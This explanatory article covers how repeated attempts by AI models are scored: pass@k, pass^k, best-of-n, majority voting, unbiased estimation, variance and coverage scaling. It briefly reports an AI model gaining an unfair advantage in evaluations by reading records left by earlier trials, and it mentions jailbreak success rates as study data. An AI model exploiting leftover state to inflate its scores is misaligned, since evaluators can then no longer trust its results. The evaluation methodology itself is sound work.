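# Pass@k, best-of-n sampling and majority voting: best-case and typical scores for AI models

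## Five ways to score several attempts at the same problem

Pass@k, best-of-n sampling and majority voting are ways of combining several attempts by an AI model at the same problem. Evaluators need them because a language model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. If a model gets some of ten attempts right and others wrong, an evaluator can report the average score, count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, or count it as solved only if all ten did.

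One model can get very different scores on the same benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a way of marking the answers), depending on how its attempts are scored. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.70% of the tasks on an average attempt. At least one of the 20 attempts succeeded on 89.35% of the tasks, and the estimated chance that all 20 would succeed was 10.93%.

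An attempt is one complete, independent run of a model on a problem. It can be a one-line answer or a long session in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Researchers often call an attempt a "sample", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a "trial". For attempts to be independent, each has to start from the same clean state. Anthropic describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials. Runs like these don't count as attempts at the same problem, because the later ones are easier.

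### Why the answers vary

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is the "sampling" in best-of-n sampling. Each later step depends on the text so far, so one unusual pick near the start can change the rest of the answer.

Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, a method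 called greedy sampling.

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. Computers round off when they add numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Similarly, in the experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors changed the answers, most of all in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

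In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much benchmark scores vary between runs. They collected 60,000 attempts from three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. With the same model and settings, the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation.

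Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 made DeepSWE-preview worse, reducing its average from 31.4% to 20.4% with the same software around it. Devstral-2 barely changed, scoring 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. Temperature can therefore change how often a model is right as well as how much its answers differ, so a success rate describes a model with particular settings.

The best temperature also depends on the score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. A small version of Codex did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which helps when only one has to be right. Evaluators of several recent models cannot make this adjustment and have to accept the variety that the provider's settings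 produce. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs users to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Setting a temperature can also produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

### The definitions

The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given problem is correct. It varies between problems, often widely. Chen and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with three programming problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

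- Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, that is, the mean of p over the benchmark's problems.
- Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over problems. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- Pass^k (say "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts are correct, averaged over problems. For a single problem it equals p^k.
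- Best-of-n is a procedure that draws n attempts and returns the one that a selector prefers. A selector is any rule for picking one attempt from several: a test suite, a rating from another model, even a random choice.
- Majority voting, also known as consensus or self-consistency, is a procedure that draws n attempts and returns the most common final answer. Despite the name, the winning answer needs only more votes than any rival, and can have far fewer than half.

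With one attempt, all five give the same number. With more, pass@k and pass^k are scores that describe the set of attempts without producing an answer. Best-of-n and majority voting are procedures that each choose one answer, and their score is how often that answer is right. A pass@10 of 72% means that, on average, at least one of ten attempts is correct on 72% of problems, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could have picked out the correct one.

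That depends on who checks the attempts. A grader is the benchmark's own scorer, which has the right answer or a set of hidden tests. A verifier is a check available when the model is in use, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a second model acting as judge. Pass@k relies on the grader. Chen and colleagues described it as the best of k samples, chosen by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" (small automatic checks of whether a program works). They contrasted this with an autocomplete tool, where a programmer has no tests ready and wants to see only one suggestion.

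"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that a further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, an oracle that used the tests to pick a passing attempt whenever there was one solved 77.5%. A selector that ignored the tests and picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. The 33-point difference is the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct but the selector picked a wrong one.

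Best-of-n matches pass@n when the person choosing among the attempts can recognise a correct one as well as any grader can. A mathematician with a formal proof checker can do this, as can a programmer whose tests cover everything that matters. With an imperfect verifier, best-of-n falls below pass@n by an amount that depends partly on how many wrong attempts the verifier accepts.

### Where the scores came from

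Pass@k is usually traced to the "success rate at B" in *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which has a slightly different meaning. *SPoC* presented a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs, and reported the share of problems it solved within a budget of B trials. The system could try candidates against public tests but had to submit a single program, which then also had to pass hidden tests. The public tests served as a verifier and the hidden tests as a grader, so the score is closer to best-of-n. With 100 trials, the success rate rose from about a quarter to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues credited Kulal's group with pass@k but dropped the requirement to submit one program, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the grader's tests.

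Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each question, extracted the final answers and returned the most frequent one, with no verifier and no extra training. Google's PaLM-540B model went from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method needs answers that software can match with each other, such as numbers, so it does not apply directly to essays or long programs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service agents, where a company cares whether the agent handles the same request properly every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on an average attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

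### Four problems

A small invented benchmark of four problems makes the differences easier to see. The model's chances on each problem are the same on every attempt. On problem A, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.1. On B, it is correct with probability 0.4 and gives each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. On C, it is correct with probability 0.2, gives one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and gives another with probability 0.2. It never solves D.

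| Problem | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Majority voting, unlimited attempts | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | one at 0.1 | 90% | almost 100% | 100% | 34.9% |
| B | 0.4 | six at 0.1 each | 40% | 99.4% | 100% | 0.01% |
| C | 0.2 | one at 0.6, one at 0.2 | 20% | 89.3% | 0% | under 0.001% |
| D | 0 | all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 37.5% | 72.2% | 50% | 8.7% |

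Best-of-10 has no column because its score depends on the selector. The score equals pass@10 (72.2%) with a perfect verifier and pass@1 (37.5%) with a random choice. A selector that favors wrong answers could do worse than random.

Pass@10 is the best-case score, and it can be high even on problems the model usually fails. The model gets problem C wrong four times out of five, but the chance of ten misses in a row is only 0.8^10, or about 11%, so its pass@10 on C is about 89%. Pass@1 is the typical score, meaning the expected result of one attempt at a problem drawn at random from the benchmark. It averages over very different problems, and 37.5% is not the success rate on any of the four. Pass^10 is the strictest score, and nearly all of it comes from problem A. The model solves A nine times out of ten, but it still fails at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

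Majority voting gives neither a best-case nor a typical score. It can discard a correct answer that appears among the attempts, as it does on C, where the most common wrong answer gets three times as many votes as the right one. It also differs from the average attempt, because with enough votes each of these problems ends up at 100% or zero, and further attempts change nothing. B rises from 40% to 100% because the wrong answers split their votes six ways, while C falls from 20% to zero. The 50% in the table is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

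Bjarnason and colleagues treat pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@3 to measure capability, pass@1 for the expected result of a single run, and pass^3 for reliability. "Capability" is a reasonable word for pass@3 if it means what the model can produce now, within three tries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explicitly warns that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor limits its performance after more training.

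The invented numbers are only slightly more extreme than some real ones. For many models in *SWE Atlas*, pass@3 was two to three times pass^3. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview had a pass^5 of 15.5%, a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% in one setup. For the stronger Devstral-2, in a different setup, the spread was narrower, at 49.1%, 63.5% and 76.2%. The gap between two models can also depend on the score used. In the business tasks that Li and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 5 led Qwen3.8-27B by about 15 points on pass@1 (66.50% to 51.70%) and by about 37 points on pass^20 (47.53% to 10.93%).

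## Estimating pass@k without bias

An evaluator sees only how many of a limited number of attempts at a problem were correct, not the model's underlying success rate p. The most direct way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and report the share of problems with at least one success. This gives the right answer on average, but each problem contributes only a yes or a no, and many of these results would change if the evaluator ran the test again. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

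If c of the n attempts at a problem are correct, their estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

### Counting subsets

If c of a model's n attempts are correct, C(n − c, k) of the possible sets of k attempts contain only wrong ones. Dividing by C(n, k), the total number of sets, gives the share with no correct attempt, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the share with at least one. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them miss both correct attempts. The other 196 include at least one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 196/252, or about 0.778.

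An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value, here 1 − (1 − p)^k. Any k of the n attempts chosen before the model runs, such as the first k, are independent, so the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate is the average, over all sets of k attempts, of a number that is 1 if the set contains a correct attempt and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the sets overlap, so the expected value of the estimate is also 1 − (1 − p)^k.

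Chen and colleagues proved the same thing with algebra. The probability of exactly i correct attempts is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), so the expected value of the fraction in the formula is the sum, for i from 0 to n − k, of

[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i).

The sum stops at n − k because with more successes, fewer than k attempts are wrong and the fraction is zero. Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum then leaves the terms C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − k − i). These are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so they add to 1. The expected value of the fraction is therefore (1 − p)^k, the chance of k failures in a row.

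### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, the subset formula gives an estimate of 0.778. Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a lower estimate of 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672.

If the true success rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, so the shortcut looks better in this case. But ten attempts would often produce one or three successes instead of two. The table lists possible outcomes when p is 0.2.

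| Correct attempts out of 10 | Chance of this result | Subset formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 0.996 or 1 | 0.969 or more |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The shortcut averages 0.594, almost 8 points too low, because one success fewer than expected lowers the estimate by 0.263, while one success more raises it by only 0.160. This asymmetry arises because the function (1 − x)^k is convex, meaning its graph curves upward, when k is 2 or more. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average input. On average, the shortcut therefore overestimates the chance of k failures, and so underestimates pass@k, whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

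The error shrinks as n grows. In the same example with 50 attempts, the shortcut averages 0.656. A laboratory that runs more attempts would therefore report a better score for an identical model. Chen and colleagues warned about this and found that some error remains even when n is more than five times k. They explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing k attempts with replacement from the n recorded attempts. The same failed attempt can then count twice, although drawing it again gives no information about what a fresh attempt would do.

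The unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and the corresponding shortcut, (c/n)^k, is biased upward, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains. With 8 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, the unbiased estimate is 0.222 and the shortcut gives 0.328.

Both formulas apply to one problem at a time, and the results are then averaged across problems. Putting a whole benchmark's pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates pass@k, because problems differ in difficulty. For the invented four-problem benchmark above, it would give a pass@10 of 99.1% when the true value is 72.2%.

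### Computing it

C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and dividing numbers of this size can cause rounding trouble. Most of the factors cancel, so software can multiply the remaining ones instead:

1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

The product has one factor for each correct attempt. In the example, the factors are 1 − 5/9 and 1 − 5/10. Their product is 0.222, so the estimate is again 0.778. With no correct attempts, the product has no factors, so it equals 1 and the estimate is 0.

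If n − c, the number of wrong attempts, is less than k, every set of k attempts contains a success, so the estimate is exactly 1. Hugging Face's scoring tool *code eval* checks for this case first and returns 1. On its own, that rule would give misleading scores when n is less than k. For example, five failures in five attempts would give a pass@10 of 100%, because five wrong attempts are fewer than ten. The tool avoids this by reporting pass@k only when every problem has at least k attempts.

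When n is less than k, the formula is undefined, and adding more problems doesn't make it possible to estimate pass@k. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving every problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, both score about 50%, however many problems there are, but their pass@2 scores are 75% and 50%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) gives the general rule that n attempts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is the model's success rate on a problem. These averages aren't enough to determine pass@k when k is larger than n.

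A forecast beyond n must therefore assume something about the shape of that distribution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested one such method with budgets of 10 to 1,000 attempts and predicted pass@k well across orders of magnitude. This supports the method on the problems tested, but another benchmark could have more problems with tiny success rates than the method assumes. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* recommends considering any forecast alongside the full range of values that the data allow.

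### How many attempts are enough

If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of a benchmark's 100 problems on any attempt, its true pass@5 is 67.2%. With exactly five attempts per problem, the standard error (roughly, the estimate's typical distance from the true value) is 4.7 percentage points. With the subset formula, it falls to 2.9 points for ten attempts per problem and about 0.6 points for 200.

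*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the exact variance of the estimate for one problem. It is the sum, for r from 1 to k, of

w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

where w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. Two sets that share attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so averaging over them removes less noise than averaging over separate sets would. When n equals k there is only one set, and the variance is that of a single yes-or-no result. As n grows, the overlaps become smaller and the variance falls. For large n it is close to k² p (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n, which follows from the delta method, the approximation that *MaP* (2025) uses.

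Since p is unknown, evaluators substitute c/n. This gives a misleading standard error of zero when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. A model that fails ten times in a row, for example, may still be able to solve the problem.

The noise in the estimate depends on k as well as on the number of attempts, n. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that when k equals n, the formula becomes the share of problems solved at least once. A pass@10 from ten attempts per problem is therefore as noisy as the direct method. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculated the largest error that any success rate could produce and settled on a minimum of two to four times k attempts per problem. This is reasonable for a large benchmark but can be too few for a small one. With 30 problems, each with a success rate of 0.2, ten attempts per problem give pass@5 a standard error of 5.3 percentage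 points, so a ten-point gap between two such models could be due to chance.

Even 200 attempts give only a rough estimate of pass@100 for a single hard problem. One of the three example problems from the Codex paper had a success rate of 0.005, which makes its true pass@100 about 39%. In 200 attempts, there is a 37% chance of no successes, which gives an estimate of 0, and a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives an estimate of 50%. The errors cancel out over many problems, so the average can be accurate even when hardly any of the individual estimates are. For cases where running many attempts is impractical, *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, proposes using the results on all the tasks to inform the estimate for each one. This can reduce noise but requires assumptions about how success rates vary between tasks.

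### More attempts or more problems

The errors discussed so far come from chance variation between attempts on a fixed set of problems. But people usually want to know how well a model does on a kind of problem, and the benchmark contains only a sample of them. A different sample would have given a different score.

Bootstrapping over problems measures this second kind of luck. The evaluator first computes the pass@k estimate for each of the benchmark's M problems, then draws M problems at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their estimates. After thousands of these draws, the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages is a 95% interval for the score. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* uses 10,000 draws for most of its intervals. To compare two conditions, it evaluates both on the same redrawn problems, so an unusually hard draw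 lowers both scores and affects the difference less. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) estimates the same kind of uncertainty more simply, by calculating the standard error from the spread of the estimates across tasks.

Treating every attempt as independent makes a score look far more precise than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The average score was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073 when calculated by task and 0.025 when all 400 attempts were pooled.

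Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview several people in one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between two of its members. Dividing n by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this correction to public logs in which two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in two mathematics benchmarks. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was between 0.41 and 0.61, so for estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at a problem were worth only 1.6 to 2.5 independent ones.

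On the harder of the two benchmarks, the smaller model had an average success rate of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48. With one attempt at each of 100 problems, the standard error of its average would be 4.4 points. It would fall to 3.1 points with either 10,000 attempts at each of the 100 problems (a million in all) or one attempt at each of 200 problems.

Each attempt was independent of the others, but the results were correlated because the problems differed in difficulty. Two attempts at an easy problem are both likely to succeed, and two at a hard one are both likely to fail. Bay and Yearick checked for any further dependence using a smaller Llama model that had attempted 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After accounting for difficulty, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007.

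The advice to add problems before adding attempts is sound for a claim about pass@1 on problems in general. For a claim about the benchmark's own problems, more attempts alone can make the error as small as needed. The figure of two attempts also doesn't apply to pass@k in general. Estimating pass@100 takes at least 100 attempts per problem, and preferably several hundred.

### Temperature and the choice of k

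An unbiased estimate of pass@k applies only to the sampling settings used, and the best temperature depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Using a single temperature for every k therefore makes some scores lower than they could be. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023) sampled 20 attempts per problem at temperature 0.8 for *VerilogEval*, a benchmark for code that describes computer hardware, and calculated pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 from those attempts. If their models behaved like Codex, a lower temperature would have given a higher pass@1, and the gain from extra attempts would have looked smaller.

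Tuning the temperature separately for each k also makes it harder to tell how much extra attempts help. A pass@1 measured at 0.2 and a pass@100 measured at 0.8 are each near the model's best, but the difference between them reflects both the 99 extra attempts and the change in temperature. Nobody who ran the model at one temperature would get both scores. An evaluator should keep the temperature fixed to measure what extra attempts add, but tune it for each model when comparing the best that two models can do at a given k.

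The temperature has to be tuned equally thoroughly for both models. When Chen and colleagues compared Codex with other groups' models, they reported the best result from three temperatures for GPT-Neo and from two for GPT-J. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favors the model tested at more temperatures, though with 200 attempts per problem the advantage would be small.

### Counting test cases as attempts

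The formula requires n to be the number of complete, independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an error in which an evaluator runs a coding agent once, sets n to the number of unit tests and sets c to the number that passed. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976. One that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, because only three tests failed and any set of five must include a pass. Neither program solved its task. The formula here gives the chance that five tests drawn at random include at least one that passed, which isn't a useful measure of the agent's ability.

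In simulated runs with three invented agents and ten tasks, this method gave pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the same formula with whole runs as attempts gave 0.00 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues call this mistake current practice, but the figures come from their own framework, so they show how much the mistake can inflate scores, not how common it is. Hugging Face's tool, for example, avoids it by counting whole programs.

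The paper correctly distinguishes passing tests from solving tasks. In a small trial on five real repair tasks, an agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task. However, "reliability@k" is a poor name for the corrected score. The score is ordinary pass@k, so an agent that succeeds once in five runs has a high reliability@5.

### The proposal to replace pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k and instead use Bayesian statistics to estimate the success rate, p. The method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, c successes in n attempts give a posterior mean of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Two successes in ten attempts give 0.25,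 and none in ten gives 0.083. The posterior also gives a credible interval, a range that contains p with a stated probability.

They tested 11 models on sets of competition mathematics questions, with 80 attempts at each question, and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of the models to settle. On one set, the Bayesian ranking needed about 44 attempts on average and the best pass@k ranking about 70. On another set, the figures were 27 and 49.

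This experiment is weaker evidence against pass@k than it looks. Each method had to reproduce the ranking of the models by their average scores over all 80 attempts, which is a pass@1 ranking. The experiment therefore shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to find which model has the best pass@1. The advantage of Hariri and colleagues' method doesn't come from its Bayesian part, since they prove that with this prior it always ranks models in the same order as the plain average.

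*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further on business tasks. The further-trained version's pass@1 was higher in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 points. At pass@5 and pass@20, the difference between the two could have been due to chance. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which pass@1 alone would not have shown.

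The stronger part of the proposal is the call to report uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621 on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the better model ranked first only 84% of the time, and it took about 199 attempts to tell the two apart with 95% confidence. If a leaderboard ranks such models from a handful of attempts, the order is mostly luck. The researchers recommend declaring no winner when the models' uncertainty intervals overlap. This cautious rule would eliminate many claims of small improvements.

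They also objected that the variance of pass@k has no exact formula, but the one given earlier is exact. Evaluators can use pass@k and a posterior together. Scorio, the group's own software, calculates pass@k with Bayesian intervals. The prior then has to be chosen carefully. If it treats all values of p as equally likely, a model that fails ten times out of ten still gets an estimated pass@5 of 31%, which is far too high for a benchmark full of problems it cannot solve. The subset formula gives 0, which may be too low for any one problem, but its estimates are right on average.

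The intervals in *Don't Pass@k* also account only for random variation between attempts at a fixed set of questions. In the simulation, 199 attempts per question are enough to tell which model is better on those 30 questions. More attempts at the same questions cannot show whether that model is also better at competition mathematics in general, because that depends on how well the 30 questions represent the subject.

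## Why pass@k keeps rising and what a rare success shows

With more attempts, pass@k can only rise or stay level. How fast it rises depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty.

On a single problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. This shrinks exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Halving it takes about three extra attempts if p is 0.2, but about 138 if p is 0.005.

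A benchmark mixes problems like these, so its average pass@k rises more slowly than pass@k on a single problem of average difficulty would. This is why assuming a 37.5% chance on every problem in the invented four-problem benchmark gave a pass@10 of 99.1%, when the correct figure was 72.2%. The chance that all ten attempts fail is almost zero on A, 0.6% on B, 10.7% on C and 100% on D. The average is 27.8%, nearly all of it from C and D.

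In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. If the problems were all equally hard for the model, its pass@10 would be 96%. Calculated from the measured success rate on each problem, its pass@10 is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

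The shortfall follows from Jensen's inequality, like the error in the shortcut estimate, but here the average is over problems instead of possible test results. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, five attempts at either one all fail 3.1% of the time. If its success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the average chance of five failures is 29.5%. Bay and Yearick prove that calculating pass@k from the average success rate is exact only when every problem has the same success rate, and that spreading the rates further apart around the same average can only widen the shortfall.

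Problems that the model never solves limit how high pass@k can rise. In the four-problem benchmark, pass@k is 64.9% at five attempts, 72.2% at ten and 74.7% at twenty, but it can never exceed 75% because the model never solves D. On a real benchmark, it is hard to tell a problem the model cannot solve from one it solves very rarely. Even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.0003.

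Below the ceiling, the rate of improvement depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so the share of problems still unsolved is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem had a success rate of 0.5, that share would fall to about 0.1% after only ten attempts.

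The even spread is one case of the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A smaller α puts more problems near zero. For large k, the share of failures is approximately

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law, so halving the failures means multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, 2^(1/α). With α = 1 the attempts have to double each time. With α = 0.25 they have to increase sixteenfold.

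Given k attempts, a model usually solves a problem if its success rate on that problem is well above 1/k, and rarely does if the rate is well below 1/k. With ten times as many attempts, it can also solve problems with success rates up to about ten times lower, so the gain in pass@k depends on how many of those problems the benchmark contains.

### Large Language Monkeys

The best-known measurements of these curves come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which used five benchmarks: school word problems (GSM8K), MATH, mathematics problems written for the Lean proof checker (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct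 made 250 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 27% | 98.44% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts per problem, a much weaker model overtook the best system at the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of the benchmark for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software solved 26.70% for $51.

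These software results depend on tests that can identify a correct repair. MATH has no such check, and most of the gain in coverage there did not carry over to the final answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage by Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems. The best of three methods for choosing a final answer went from 40.50% to 41.41%, or 53 problems, because voting and learned ratings seldom selected the rare correct answers.

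Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts, with some clear exceptions, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean problems. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If one model needs ten times as many attempts to reach 40% coverage as to reach 20%, others in its family also need about ten times as many, though they reach 20% after a different number of attempts.

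### Predicting the curve

The power law was puzzling at first, because the chance of failing every attempt at any one problem should shrink exponentially as attempts increase. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the Pythia results on MATH and jailbreaking attempts, which try to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The failure rate did shrink exponentially for each problem and prompt, and only the averages across them followed power laws.

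They then proved that, under mild conditions, −log(pass@k) shrinks like k^(−b) if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). (When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the share of failures.) The theorem also explains why jailbreaking Llama 3 8B was an exception. Success rose faster than any power law because every prompt worked within the budget and there was no long tail of nearly impossible ones.

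A forecaster can therefore estimate the distribution of success rates and calculate the curve from it, instead of extending a line through the first few points. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, by an overlapping group of researchers, explains why extending the line is less accurate. The points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at larger values of k than those measured.

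Their alternative fits a beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem and uses most of the attempts on the hardest problems. Problems that a model solves 25% and 75% of the time both have a pass@100 of almost 100%, so measuring their success rates precisely would waste attempts. In a simplified version of the task, the best allocation gives the most attempts to problems with success rates near 1/(2k), or 0.5% for pass@100. On real data, the group could not clearly separate the benefit of this allocation from that of the better fit, though the allocation helped a lot on some synthetic benchmarks. The method also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it does not cover an agent that learns from error messages or an attacker who adapts each prompt to the last refusal.

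### From one success to an ability

A high pass@k is often taken as evidence that a model "can" solve the problems. That inference has several premises:

1. The grader was right to accept the successful attempt.
2. Guessing would rarely produce a success in k attempts.
3. The model reached the answer by valid reasoning.
4. Having the ability means being able to succeed within k attempts, not succeeding most of the time.

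Graders make mistakes, and one wrongly accepted attempt out of many is enough to count a problem as solved. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, although removing those problems barely changed their findings. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer in the answer key. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller, weaker 8B model sometimes did and got credit for it.

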